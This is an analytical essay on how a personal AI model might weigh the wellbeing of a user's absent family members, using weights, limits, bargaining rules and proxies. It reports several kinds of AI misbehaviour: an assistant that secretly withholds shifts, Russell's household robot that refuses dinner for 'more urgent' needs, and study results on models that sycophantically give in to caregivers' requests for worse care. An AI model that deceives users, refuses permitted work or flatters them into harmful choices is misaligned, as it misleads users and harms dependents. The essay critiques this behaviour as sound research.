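### Small losses and missed chances

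Even with a good baseline, a limit can fail if the assistant applies it to each decision separately. Suppose full overtime means 200 evenings away, and the child loses 0.01 points each evening, or two points in total. Any workable limit has to allow losses as small as 0.01 points. If the parent accepts one shift at a time, the assistant approves all 200, and the child ends the year with 2 points.

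Some side-effect penalties compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, which makes this worse. By October, doing nothing means leaving 150 booked evenings in place, and one more hardly matters by comparison. The assistant needs to keep a running total and compare it with a baseline that stays fixed for the year. It could count evenings, which are much easier to measure than wellbeing, and a maximum of three a week would do. The count would still miss shifts that the parent arranged by phone, and it would have to carry over between conversations to be of any use.

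An assistant also needs to keep a separate total of the harm to each dependent. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) shows that the obvious method, adding up everyone's expected harm, can lead to inappropriate answers. If the assistant kept one total for the whole family, a good year for the spouse could hide harm to the child.

Running totals don't help with omissions. Suppose the assistant is searching the parent's inbox for shift offers and finds a message the parent hasn't seen from the school about a free eye test, with a deadline on Friday. If the assistant says nothing, the child is no worse off than with no assistant, so its silence doesn't breach a limit with D as its baseline. A developer who wants the assistant to mention the eye test needs a different kind of rule, such as a duty to pass on important things it comes across. This duty would require much less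 of the assistant than a floor under the child's wellbeing.

### Leaving an abusive husband

Some dependents should lose something when an assistant helps its user. Suppose a woman whose husband controls her money and reads her messages asks an assistant to help her find a flat. He counts as a dependent because he is her spouse, and he will be worse off when she leaves. If the limit protects his wellbeing at its present level, the assistant can't help her leave. A limit on how much influence he can lose is even worse, because his influence over her is what she needs to escape.

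One option is to allow harm that prevents something worse. Beckers and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that swerves into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, because otherwise it would have hit a stationary car and injured him more severely. They say the car harmed Bob but didn't "strictly" harm him, since the alternative was worse *for Bob*. This reasoning would allow full overtime in a household close to eviction, where the overtime might be bad for the child but losing his home would be worse. It wouldn't allow the harm to the husband, who would be better off if his wife stayed.

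Defining the baseline by what a person is entitled to gives the right answer. The husband has no claim to his wife's wages or companionship, so losing them doesn't put him below his baseline. The same is true in a divorce without abuse. So for a competent adult, a limit should probably protect specific things they have a claim to, such as their share of the savings, their medical information and contact with their children, rather than their overall happiness.

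However, the assistant has to judge those claims after hearing only one side. The husband might ask the same assistant to help him "protect the family's savings" by moving his wife's wages into an account she can't use. A limit based on entitlement would stop him only if the assistant found out whose money it was.

### When more influence is not better

Empowerment is a better measure for some dependents than for others, and it suits a spouse fairly well. Suppose the user's spouse could spend Thursday evenings at choir practice, with a friend or at home. If the user starts working every Thursday evening and nobody else can look after their child, the spouse has to stay home. The spouse has lost influence, and an assistant could notice this without knowing which option the spouse prefers.

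It may also suit a frail parent. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner single out caregiving in *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, an earlier abstract of the same research, as a setting where a helper may want to improve someone's general autonomy and not just complete a task. A mother who can no longer leave the house when she chooses has lost something important even if her meals arrive on time.

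But a measure of how much influence people have can fail to reflect what they use it for. Krakovna and colleagues noted that empowerment could stay the same if an AI replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase. Likewise, a spouse who loses Thursday evenings and gains Monday evenings has just as many free evenings, but can no longer go to the choir, which meets on Thursdays.

Having more influence can be worse for small children. A stair gate reduces a toddler's empowerment because fewer of her movements affect where she ends up. A limit on lost empowerment would therefore count the gate as a harm, even though nearly every parent would rather have it.

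Influence over their parents still matters to babies. When mothers in the phone experiments were texting, their babies' bids for attention had less effect, so the babies lost empowerment in the ordinary sense. Yang and colleagues' simulations wouldn't detect this loss because they record only where a person is standing. A useful measure for babies would have to include how the parent responds.

Even that might not be enough for the six-year-old. With one parent at work every evening and the other exhausted, he may get his way about bedtime more easily. His influence over his evenings would then go up while his wellbeing fell from 4 to 2.

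## Giving dependents a weight in the objective

A limit ignores everything above its line, which is why the assistant preferred half the overtime (B) to the fifth plan and cost the child two points to earn the parent 0.1. The assistant can avoid such choices if it counts the family's wellbeing as part of what it tries to maximise:

u + λ(s + c)

The *assigned weight* λ is how much the assistant values a point of a dependent's wellbeing relative to a point of the user's. Someone other than the user sets it, most likely the developer. The fifth plan scores higher than B when λ is above 0.05.

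The assistant moves from full overtime (A) to B when λ passes 2/5 (0.4), and from B to a few evenings of work (C) when λ passes 3/2 (1.5). Each threshold is the parent's loss from the move divided by the family's gain. The formula for the parent's own preferences is the same with α in place of λ, so α has the same thresholds.

Unlike α, which describes what one parent wants, λ is the same for every parent. With λ at 0.5, a parent who cares nothing for the family gets B. A devoted parent who would have chosen C also gets B, unless the assistant lets users ask for more than λ requires.

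A developer could also give the spouse and the child separate weights. B then beats A if three times the spouse's weight plus twice the child's is more than 2. Suppose the developer gives the spouse no weight, because it seems condescending to manage a competent adult's wellbeing. B then wins only if the child's weight is above 1, which means a point for the child counts for more than a point for the parent. The child's weight has to be this high because a good part of the case against full overtime in this family comes from its effect on the spouse.

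### Sums, products and the worst-off person

A weighted sum is only one way to combine three people's wellbeing into one number. The table applies four rules to the example, with the best option under each rule in bold.

| Plan | Equal sum | Product | Lowest score | Product of gains over D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: full overtime | 15 | 60 | 2 | ruled out |
| B: half the overtime | **18** | **192** | 4 | **0** |
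| C: a few evenings, more time at home | 17 | 180 | **5** | ruled out |
| D: the assistant does nothing | 15 | 120 | 4 | **0** |

The equal sum is the weighted sum with λ = 1. It works only if a point represents the same amount of wellbeing for everyone. If the child's points represented twice as much wellbeing as the parent's, C would have the highest total, 23 to 22.

Multiplying the scores favours plans that don't leave anyone with very little, because one low score makes the whole product small. The rule doesn't require everyone's scores to be in the same units. If we doubled all the child's scores, every product would double and B would still win. But the result does depend on where each person's scale starts. If we took one point off each of the child's scores, C would win by 150 to 144. So a designer who used this rule would have to decide what zero wellbeing means for a six-year-old.

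The third rule chooses the plan whose worst-off person has the most. It selects C, where the lowest score is the parent's 5. To apply this rule, we have to know whether a parent on 5 really is worse off than a child on 6, but not by how much. The rule also ignores everyone except the worst-off person. It ranks B and D equally because the child has 4 in both, although B is better for the parent and the spouse. Comparing the second-lowest scores would break that tie in B's favour.

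The last column comes from bargaining theory. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that people who bargain should compare each possible deal with what happens if they fail to agree. They should rule out any deal that leaves someone below that fallback, then pick the remaining deal with the highest product of gains. With D as the fallback, A is out because the spouse and child lose, and C is out because the parent does. B gives gains of 2, 1 and 0. Because the child gains nothing, the product is zero, and the rule ranks B equal to doing nothing.

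Following B for eight months of the year and C for four would solve this. Assuming that scores average over the months, the parent would get 7 points, the spouse 6 and the child about 4.7. Everyone would do better than under D, and no other mixture of the plans has a higher product.

Bargaining is attractive because it measures each person's gains only against that person's own fallback, so nobody needs to compare one person's wellbeing with another's. But it favours whoever can best do without a deal, and a six-year-old has very little to bargain with. If the parent would otherwise book full overtime by phone, the fallback is plan A. Every other plan leaves the parent worse off, so the child stays at 2.

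### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The best-known argument for adding is a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give an unusually clear account of it. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The value of a gamble, both for each person and overall, is the average of the values of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
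- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is called Ex-Ante Pareto.

Suppose the spouse would like Thursdays free for choir practice and the child would like a bedtime story from the parent. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives both of them what they want and tails gives neither. In the second, heads gives only the spouse's wish and tails only the child's. Each has a 50% chance either way, so the two tosses are equally good for both people, and by the second assumption they are equally good overall. By the first assumption, each toss is worth the average of its outcomes, so if *V* is overall value,

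½*V*(both) + ½*V*(neither) = ½*V*(spouse only) + ½*V*(child only)

If we set the value of helping neither at zero and double both sides, the value of helping both equals the value of helping the spouse plus the value of helping the child. The full theorem extends this to any number of people and outcomes.

Some philosophers reject the second assumption for gambles. A parent might prefer the first toss because nobody ends up watching someone else get their wish, even though the chances are the same.

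However, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about what a friendly AI should aim at, argues that an AI that doesn't add up people's interests can make choices that are bad for everyone. Suppose one plan gives the spouse 6 points and the child 2, or the reverse, with equal odds depending on which shifts come up. Another gives them 3 each for certain. The spouse and child would each average 4 points under the first plan, but an assistant that maximised the lowest final score would choose the second.

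The result is useful even if a family only nearly satisfies the second assumption. Nascimento (2025) proves in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that a group's judgments stay close to a weighted sum if they violate that assumption only slightly.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so a λ of 0.1 is as consistent with it as a λ of 1. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, under which it makes no difference *who* has which level of wellbeing. That principle is natural for a government but strange to impose on a parent's assistant, since the usual view is that people may favour their own projects to some extent.

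Another objection, from the economist Amartya Sen, is that the numbers the theorem adds may not be amounts of wellbeing. If they were the square roots of those amounts, for instance, it would be better for two people to have 5 points of wellbeing each than for one to have 10 and the other none. The choice in the example would stay the same, because B still beats C by 7.28 to 7.14.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version has an advantage for families because it concerns what is *good for* each person rather than what each person prefers. The child therefore counts even though he has no opinion about gambles over his father's shifts.

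### Which methods need the family to take part

AI researchers have built weights into several kinds of system. Some of these can include people who never use the system, and others can't.

An *assistance game* is a model in which a robot works for a person without knowing exactly what that person wants, and learns this from what the person does. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people. Each person first shows the robot what they like by doing a task themselves. The robot estimates everyone's preferences and then acts to maximise a combination of them, usually the sum.

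When a robot learns from several people, one of them may gain by misleading it. In one simulation, a robot learned from two people's demonstrations in a small grid world. The second person did best by behaving naturally when the two liked some of the same things, but did better by misleading the robot when they had no preferences in common. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that this is hard to avoid. If the demonstrations matter little in themselves, a predictable method can remove the incentive to mislead only if it allows just two possible outcomes or lets one person decide.

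Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) later found a way around the theorem. People have less reason to misrepresent their preferences if their own demonstrations also affect them directly. In a vote among three people with three options, a voter could gain from manipulation under a third of their possible preferences, but that fell to a ninth when the vote also had direct consequences for the voter.

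None of this helps a six-year-old, because the robot learns about people only from their demonstrations and he doesn't give any. Newer work on language models has much the same gap because, as Chen and colleagues point out, it mainly considers people who all use a shared assistant directly.

The "considerate" rewards of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues are much better suited to people who are absent. The robot adds to its own reward an estimate of how well others will be able to do after it has finished, multiplied by a "caring coefficient" that works like λ. The others don't have to do anything, and the robot doesn't need to be told who they are, as long as it has a range of guesses about what they might want.

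In one of the team's simulations, two agents must each build a box in a workshop with only one key. Every step subtracts a point. The table shows how the results change with the first agent's caring coefficient.

| Caring coefficient | What the first agent does | First agent | Second agent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| From about 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
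| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses one point by returning the key and saves the second 90, so a coefficient λ of just over 1/90 is enough to make it return the key. With a λ above 1, the first agent sacrifices much more without improving the total. Some favours to a family are similar. A parent loses almost nothing by swapping a shift that clashes with the school play, and an assistant with a λ of 0.05 would probably suggest it. A developer could get many of these benefits without deciding how much a child should count against a parent's career.

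Large weights can also hurt other dependents. In another example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses the second agent's garden. The first agent walks through the garden if it gives the owner no weight, and goes around if it gives the owner a weight of 1. With a weight of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces the third agent to go around too. Similarly, an assistant that gave a frail grandmother a very high weight might fill the week with visits to her and leave too little time for the child.

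Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know how to estimate realistically what others want, or how to set the coefficients when people's rewards are on different scales. A coefficient could also be negative, which would make the robot try to harm someone. The simulations show that a weight can work when the numbers are known, but even then it doesn't always. Yang and colleagues' joint objective helped the bystander in only about half of the layouts and reduced the user's reward.

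The third line of research concerns recommender systems, the software that suggests songs, films or products. In *Beyond Personalization*, Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues (2019) argued that these systems should represent several parties' interests. They considered only the people who receive recommendations, the suppliers and the platform, which leaves out the recipients' families.

Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, widened the list to include "downstream" stakeholders, whom the user's choices affect. Their example is a system that recommends children's books to teachers. The children never see the recommendations but receive the books, much as the child in the example family lives with the evenings that result from the user's choices.

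Burke and colleagues describe several ways to judge such a system overall. One is a weighted sum of the measures. Another turns some measures into requirements, like the limits in the previous section. A third trains a model on experts' choices between pairs of results. They also warn that a good average can hide poor results for particular people. The system can run without the children's involvement, but Burke and colleagues want every group to help choose the measures and check that they reflect its goals. A 14-year-old could do this reasonably well. A six-year-old could say that he misses his father at bedtime, but he couldn't check whether "4 points" describes his year accurately.

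### Setting the weight from one person's account

A parent could reasonably ask what right a software company has to give their son's interests a weight of 0.5 or 2. Nobody elected the company, and it has never met him. The state has some authority over children's welfare, but it mostly uses it to prevent serious harm, not to tell parents how to trade their own wellbeing against their children's.

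Developers could answer that giving dependents a weight of zero is also a choice. That is true when a request is vague, because the assistant has to pick a plan. But if the parent explicitly asks for full overtime and the assistant books it, the company has left the parent to judge how much the child's interests count, rather than setting their weight at zero.

People also don't need to agree on an exact weight. Any λ between 0.4 and 1.5 leads to B, so someone who thinks the child should count half as much as the parent would book the same shifts as someone who thinks they should count equally. In another family, the range could be much narrower, higher or lower. If moving from A to B gave the spouse and child only one point between them, λ would have to be above 2 for B to beat A.

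The assistant also has to guess everyone's scores. With λ at 1, B beats A by three points, so a moderate mistake wouldn't make full overtime the best plan again. B beats C by only one point, so C would be better if the child's true score under it were above 7. Higher weights make such mistakes more serious, and the largest weights would apply to the people the assistant knows least. At λ = 2, a one-point error about the child shifts the total by two points.

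One response to this uncertainty is to use the family's expected gain. Suppose the assistant estimates that B is equally likely to give the family five points more than A or no more. The expected gain is 2.5 points, and λ must be above 0.8 for the assistant to choose B. So an assistant that has little information about a family will lean towards what the user asked for, which seems right. It also has a reason to ask a question or two before booking anything.

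But the answers come from the parent, who may have a reason to distort them. Suppose a parent knows that the assistant uses a λ of 1 but still wants full overtime. The parent can get the assistant to favor A by mentioning neither the spouse nor the child. Leaving out only the child fails, because B still beats A by 14 to 13 on the parent's and spouse's scores. The parent could also claim that the spouse loves quiet evenings and the child hardly notices who puts him to bed, which works if it raises their combined score under A from 5 to more than 8.

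Some lies hurt the liar, as in Fickinger and colleagues' second paper. For example, a parent who pretends to have no child will get a schedule with no time for the school run. But a parent who falsely says their spouse doesn't mind avoids this kind of harm unless the spouse finds out.

Giving dependents a weight in the objective could lead parents to hide their family from the assistant, which may be a bigger problem than the occasional bad plan. Parents have no reason to do this when the assistant serves only their wishes. But if mentioning a son leads to fewer shifts, some parents will stop mentioning him, and the assistant will no longer be able to warn them about his school play.

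### Russell's household robot

In a 2017 talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a household robot that cares about too many people. Someone comes home after a hard day and asks it to make dinner, and it answers that there are people "in more urgent need". Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won’t feed you the cat)* reports another version, in which the robot abandons the family to help poor people in Sudan.

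Russell discusses this problem further in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), and the economist Robin Hanson quotes the main passages in his review, *Russell's Human Compatible*. Russell imagines a robot, Robbie, that belongs to a woman named Harriet. If Robbie cares only about Harriet, he will find countless legal ways to benefit her at other people's expense, such as cutting in line at the checkout. But if he cares about everyone equally, nobody will buy him. Russell concludes that Robbie needs some special loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid, and that society might have to compensate her when it wants him to help others.

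Giving dependents a weight is much less demanding than giving everyone in the world equal concern. There are billions of strangers, many in desperate need, so even small weights for each could together outweigh anything Harriet wants. The example family has only two dependents, and most parents already want their dependents to do well.

The parent's alternatives still limit how high the weight can go. A λ above 1.5 leads to C, which creates the same problem as a floor of 5 points for the child. The parent does better without the assistant and may book full overtime by phone. One remedy is to maximise u + λ(s + c) only among plans that leave the user at least as well off as doing nothing. The assistant then picks B for any λ above 0.4, and a user who wants C can still ask for it.

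Burke and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in a simulation of a shop whose recommender system balances what customers want against what earns the shop the most. If the system recommends only products with a predicted rating above 4.9, few of them are very profitable, but if it accepts anything above 3.0, customers turn down many of the recommendations. Profit is highest with a cut-off of 4.5. An assistant that pushed the child's interests too hard might likewise achieve less for him than one that pushed gently.

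Competition makes this harder. If a rival assistant books full overtime without question, the parent will compare the 8 points under B with 10 instead of 6. A single company then can't give children even a modest weight without losing the parents who most want to avoid it, and their children are the ones the weight should protect. A common standard could prevent that, but it would give whoever wrote it influence over many families. Compensation, as Russell suggests, is another option. A government could subsidise assistants that give children some weight, although voters probably wouldn't be enthusiastic.

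Hanson objects to Russell that any extra weight on Harriet could still lead Robbie to steal or jump queues for her. The same problem arises in families, since an assistant with a λ of 0.3 still books full overtime. Hanson also argues that if nearly everyone has a robot, other people's robots will watch for Robbie's tricks and discourage them. That may prevent queue-jumping, but it doesn't protect a six-year-old, who has no robot and whose father would presumably control it if the child had one.

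### Weights the user can see or choose

An assistant that secretly gives weight to the child's interests deceives the parent in much the same way as one that secretly turns down shifts. Suppose the parent writes "find me as much evening work as you can", and the assistant returns only half the available shifts because it has given weight to the child's interests. Even if it doesn't mention the rest, the parent will assume that it looked for as many as possible.

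Companies may still be tempted to hide the weights. Burke and colleagues note that recommendation platforms rarely discuss whose interests they serve besides the user's, although serving several parties is standard practice. Platforms usually label their suggestions with something like "Recommended for you". Spotify is a partial exception, since it admits that commercial considerations may influence what it recommends, but it does so at the bottom of an information page, where few listeners are likely to have seen it.

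Disclosing in the terms of service that the assistant gives weight to a child's interests would do little for a parent. It would be more honest for the assistant to explain itself when that weight changes its suggestion: "I've suggested half the shifts, because taking all of them would leave you almost no weekday evenings with your son. Would you like the rest as well?" The parent can then say yes, so the weight affects what the assistant suggests without limiting what the parent can get.

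Telling users about the weight makes it easier for them to get around it. Burke and colleagues describe platforms that similarly fear suppliers will misdescribe their products if they understand the ranking. But a parent who can override the suggestion just by asking has little need to lie about their family. Most of the incentive to mislead comes from weights that the user can't refuse.

A parent could also state their own care weight in advance instead of having one assigned. They could set it on a calm Sunday and have it apply to a hurried request on the bus. They wouldn't have to name a number, because choosing between A and B and between B and C is enough to estimate the weight. The assistant must then use the weight with the parent's own wellbeing, not with preferences that already include the family, or it will count the child twice.

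Choosing the weight in advance also makes the assistant more predictable. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a robot that tries to increase people's ability to reach their goals. The paper argues that such a robot would make binding commitments about its own behaviour where it could, because people plan better when they know how it will react. A parent who has set a weight knows roughly what the assistant will do with a vague request. The spouse could know too, if the couple chose the weight together.

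The drawback of letting parents choose the weight is that the children who most need protection may get none. A devoted parent will set a high weight and would probably have looked after the child's evenings anyway, while an indifferent one can set it to zero. The developer could set a minimum weight, but this would change the plan only for parents who would have chosen less, and they are the ones who will question the company's right to set it.

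## Having someone speak for the absent person

Giving the child a weight determines how much his interests count, but it adds no information about him. If the parent wrongly assumes that the spouse doesn't mind doing bedtime alone, or forgets that the child's swimming lesson is on Tuesdays, no value of λ will correct the mistake. Another approach is to have someone present the absent person's side before the parent decides.

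A *proxy* is a person or system that speaks for someone who is absent. One example is a guardian ad litem, whom a judge may appoint to represent a child in a custody dispute. The guardian can visit the home and talk to the child's teachers, and then makes a recommendation to a judge who has nothing to gain from the result. An assistant speaking for the child can't visit anyone, and it has to make its case to the parent who wants the overtime.

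### What the person would choose, and what is good for them

*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* defines the two main standards for a proxy. Under *substituted judgment*, the proxy tries to make the choice the person would have made. Under *best interests*, the proxy picks whatever is best for the person's overall wellbeing. The two can conflict, as when a grandmother would rather risk a fall at home than be safe in a care home.

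Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" when courts, public authorities, lawmakers and welfare institutions take actions concerning children. Article 12 gives children who can form their own views the right to express them on matters that affect them. Those views carry more weight as the child matures, but decision-makers don't have to follow them. In legal proceedings, a representative can speak for the child. The convention binds states, so it doesn't set rules for a parent's AI assistant.

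For a baby, only the best-interests standard makes sense, because a baby has no settled values from which to infer a choice. One might instead predict what the child will think as an adult, and Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) consider using AI to do this in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*. They discuss Hannah Jones, a seriously ill British girl who refused a heart transplant, later changed her mind, and said at 18 that she was glad she had. If a computer had predicted her later view, should her doctors have overruled her refusal?

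Wilkinson and his co-authors conclude that such predictions can't serve as substituted judgment for a child. Being glad afterwards that something happened is different from choosing it. The decision can also shape the later opinion. A boy may grow up thinking that good fathers work every evening, or that they stay at home, depending on what his own father did. A prediction of his adult view would then support whichever plan his father picked. Wilkinson and his co-authors still think predictions could provide some evidence about what is good for a child.

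A teenager needs a mixture of the two standards. Wilkinson and colleagues consider how well a young person understands the choice, how serious and reversible it is, and how much distress overruling them would cause. Suppose a father wants to move to another city and his 14-year-old daughter wants to stay. She understands what changing schools means, and the move would be hard to undo and might make her miserable for a year. A good proxy would tell the father what she wants and, separately, what seems good for her, so he can see where the two differ.

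Substituted judgment suits a spouse only as a stopgap, because the spouse can usually answer for themselves. It is better suited to a parent with advanced dementia, since the parent once had settled values but can no longer explain them.

### How well relatives guess

Medical researchers have tested human proxies by asking patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, then asking their relatives to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies. The proxies were right about 68% of the time, and doctors did worse than relatives. Proxies chosen by the patients were no more accurate than the next of kin whom the law would appoint, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

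The evidence on whether earlier discussion improves accuracy is somewhat mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with 29% higher accuracy. Across the studies the paper covers, agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

Even these percentages can make proxies look better than they are. In the stroke scenarios of *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, proxies correctly predicted 96% of patients' answers about whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5% of the patients wanted it, so guessing "yes" every time would have been more accurate. Across all four scenarios, the proxies were right 76.5% of the time, close to what chance would produce given how lopsided many of the answers were.

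Shalowitz and colleagues tried a similar shortcut on purpose. Their rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and wouldn't want it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for relatives judging the same scenarios. The scenarios were probably easier than average, which would explain why the relatives did better than their usual 68%.

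Couples also overestimate how well they know each other's wishes. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) asked 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over about their partners' end-of-life wishes. More than 80% thought they knew these wishes rather well or very well, but the share who answered exactly right ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question. An exact match is a strict test because most questions had a four-point scale, but nearly 42% were wrong even about whether choosing where to die was important to their partner. People who said they knew their partner's general wishes very well got about two thirds of a question more right, out of 11, than those who said they didn't.

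Proxies make mistakes partly because they bring in their own wishes. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2020), in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. Other proxies aren't mainly trying to predict the patient's wishes. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of proxies focused more on the patient's wellbeing than on what the patient would have preferred.

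It's hard to say how much of this applies to evening work. Couples talk about bedtimes far more often than about what they would want in a coma, so the parent may be quite good at predicting how the spouse feels about Thursday evening work. But the relatives in these studies gained nothing by guessing wrong, whereas this parent gets the overtime if the spouse is said not to mind. Overconfidence seems to be the finding most likely to apply here.

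### Asking the user about the other person's view

The simplest design has the assistant ask "What would your spouse say about this?" before it books anything. Answering takes the parent a few seconds and requires no new data about the spouse. The question may also remind the parent of something the spouse has already said, which is useful because an assistant's approving replies tend to leave the other person out.

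Current models seldom ask this kind of question, at least in medical conversations. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) built 450 cases in which a user seeks advice about a child, an ageing parent or a pet. In some conversations, the user kept asking for an option that was worse for the patient. In one, a parent wanted acid-reducing medicine for a baby who was only spitting up, and Claude Sonnet 5 explained its objections but offered the medicine anyway.

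The researchers tested whether it mattered whose preference it was by having the same request come from either the patient or the patient's adult child in 112 cases about older adults. By the fifth exchange, the request had raised the rate at which models switched from good advice to bad by 35.4 percentage points when it came from the patient and by 33.4 when it came from the son or daughter. That difference could easily be due to chance. A patient has some right to choose a worse treatment for herself, but her daughter has much less right to choose it for her, so one might hope models would give in to the daughter less often.

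When the daughter or son pressed for the worse option, the models rarely asked what the patient wanted or suggested finding out. They did so in 12.6% of the replies where they first gave bad advice, and in 17.5% of the final replies when their advice had stayed good throughout.

The size of these effects is uncertain. An AI model judged the advice, and two medical trainees also reviewed a sample of it. Both trainees saw the same pattern as the model, but they found that pressure raised switching by 17 to 20 points, while the model's ratings of the same sample showed a 47-point rise. The simulated relatives were also more persistent than many real ones.

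Mishra and colleagues also tried telling the models to put appropriate care for the patient first while acknowledging what the caregiver wanted. In the cases about children, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of bad switches fell from 40.1% to 32.4%, and Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 56.7% to 42.1%. A standing instruction helps a little, but the models still often make bad switches when a parent pushes.

### Having the model argue the child's side

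An assistant could go further and itself argue the child's case. Suppose the parent thinks the child would score 4 under full overtime (A), the same as now, but he would really score 2. The parent is right about everything else. The table shows how the parent would choose between A and half the overtime (B) before and after hearing that case.

| Parent's care weight (α) | Believes the child would score 4 under A | Learns that he would score 2 |
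| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.4 | A | A |
| Between 0.4 and about 0.67 | A | **B** |
| Above about 0.67 | B | B |

The upper threshold comes from the parent's mistaken scores. A seems to be worth 10 + 7α and B is worth 8 + 10α, so B scores higher only if α is above 2/3. With the correct score for the child, the threshold is 0.4, as before.

So the case for the child changes the plan for parents who care a moderate amount and have misjudged the effect on him. Devoted parents would have chosen B anyway. Parents with an α below 0.4 will still book full overtime after hearing the case, unless hearing it also makes them care more. This is the main weakness of an advocate who has no power over the decision. A guardian ad litem can persuade a judge to rule against a parent's wishes, but here the parent decides. Some parents may even feel better about choosing A because they have listened to the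 case for the child.

Which option the assistant argues for also matters. Someone speaking only for the child would ask for a few evenings of work (C), where he scores 6, and most parents with an α below 1.5 would say no. If the assistant presents C as the only decent option, a parent might dismiss the whole argument and book A. The assistant would help the child more if it also pointed out that B is much better for him than A.

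In reality the assistant doesn't know that the child would score 2, or how sad he will be in March. It can honestly say that full overtime leaves almost no weekday bedtimes with him, and that one of the shifts is on the night of the school play.

The risk of inventing the person's views is greater with a spouse, because a language model can easily write a convincing speech in the spouse's voice. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) makes this criticism of proposals to train a model on a patient's emails and posts to predict the patient's treatment choices. If the patient wrote something relevant, the family would do better to read it. If not, the model will still produce an answer that sounds like the patient, and nobody can tell that it is based on what people in general tend to say.

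Marchegiani gives the example of Alice, who told her family for years that withdrawing life support was a sin but recently told a friend that she had begun to doubt this. A model trained on all her messages would probably repeat the older view, because more of her messages express it. Marchegiani would rather have software find what the person actually wrote and show it word for word, with the date and context. In the example family, the assistant could show the parent the spouse's email asking for no work on Thursdays. The email is better evidence than an imagined complaint, and the parent can see that the request was about Thursdays, not evening work in general.

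Models can predict people fairly well when they have good information about them. Marchegiani cites an experiment by Park and colleagues in which models correctly inferred people's preferences 84% of the time from transcripts of interviews with them. An assistant that has no interview with the spouse, only the parent's complaints about Thursdays, would presumably do worse, but its answers would sound just as confident.

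### Asking the person

The obvious alternative to a proxy for a spouse is to ask the spouse. The assistant shouldn't message the spouse unprompted, but it can suggest a conversation, find an evening for it or draft a message for the parent to send.

The draft could be quite useful, because people often word such questions to get the answer they want. "You don't mind if I work a bit more this year, do you?" will probably get a yes. An assistant could instead give the spouse something specific to object to: "I can get extra shifts five evenings a week or about half that. Five would pay more, but you'd do nearly every bedtime. What do you think?"

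A six-year-old can't judge whether his father should work a year of overtime, but he may be able to say which evening he most wants him at home. Asking him is roughly in line with Article 12, and it gives the parent information that nobody else has. The parent should be careful not to make the boy feel that he is deciding whether the family can pay its bills.

The drawback is that the assistant still has to rely on the user's account of what the absent person said. A parent who expects the spouse to say no can skip the conversation and tell the assistant it went well.

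### A neutral system that hears both

A system that talks to both adults would avoid this problem. Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested one in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, pairing up 344 people to negotiate the sale of a web address. In each pair, one person played a geography teacher who had bought the address by mistake, and the other played a small business owner who wanted it. In half of the experiment, any deal the pair reached was final.

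In the other half, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately after the deal about what they wanted, then used both interviews to write a new proposal. The new deal replaced the old one only if both people accepted it. While the price is open, a buyer will hide being in a hurry because the seller could charge more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer has less reason to hide it, which is why the interviews came after the deal.

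Both people accepted the new proposal in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). On a seven-point scale, people in this group rated the final deal 5.64 on average for satisfaction and 5.55 for fairness, compared with 4.90 and 4.84 in the group without the system. The proposals kept the price the same in 73 of the 75 pairs. They added other terms, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer.

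That acceptance rate is impressive, especially since older negotiation software did far worse. Yang and Nyarko cite a study in which only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it. But the deals in this experiment had a lot of room for improvement, because only 16% of the pairs who used the system had agreed on anything besides the price. The comparison group also had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention of being interviewed. The participants were strangers playing roles for a bonus of up to $3.

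If the example couple used such a system, the result would depend on their fallback, as it did under the bargaining rule. Both would accept B over doing nothing (D), but if they had already settled on full overtime, the parent would reject B. The system could then adjust only the details, much as it left the price unchanged in the experiment. It might suggest swapping Thursday evenings for Saturday mornings, or spending some of the extra pay on a babysitter.

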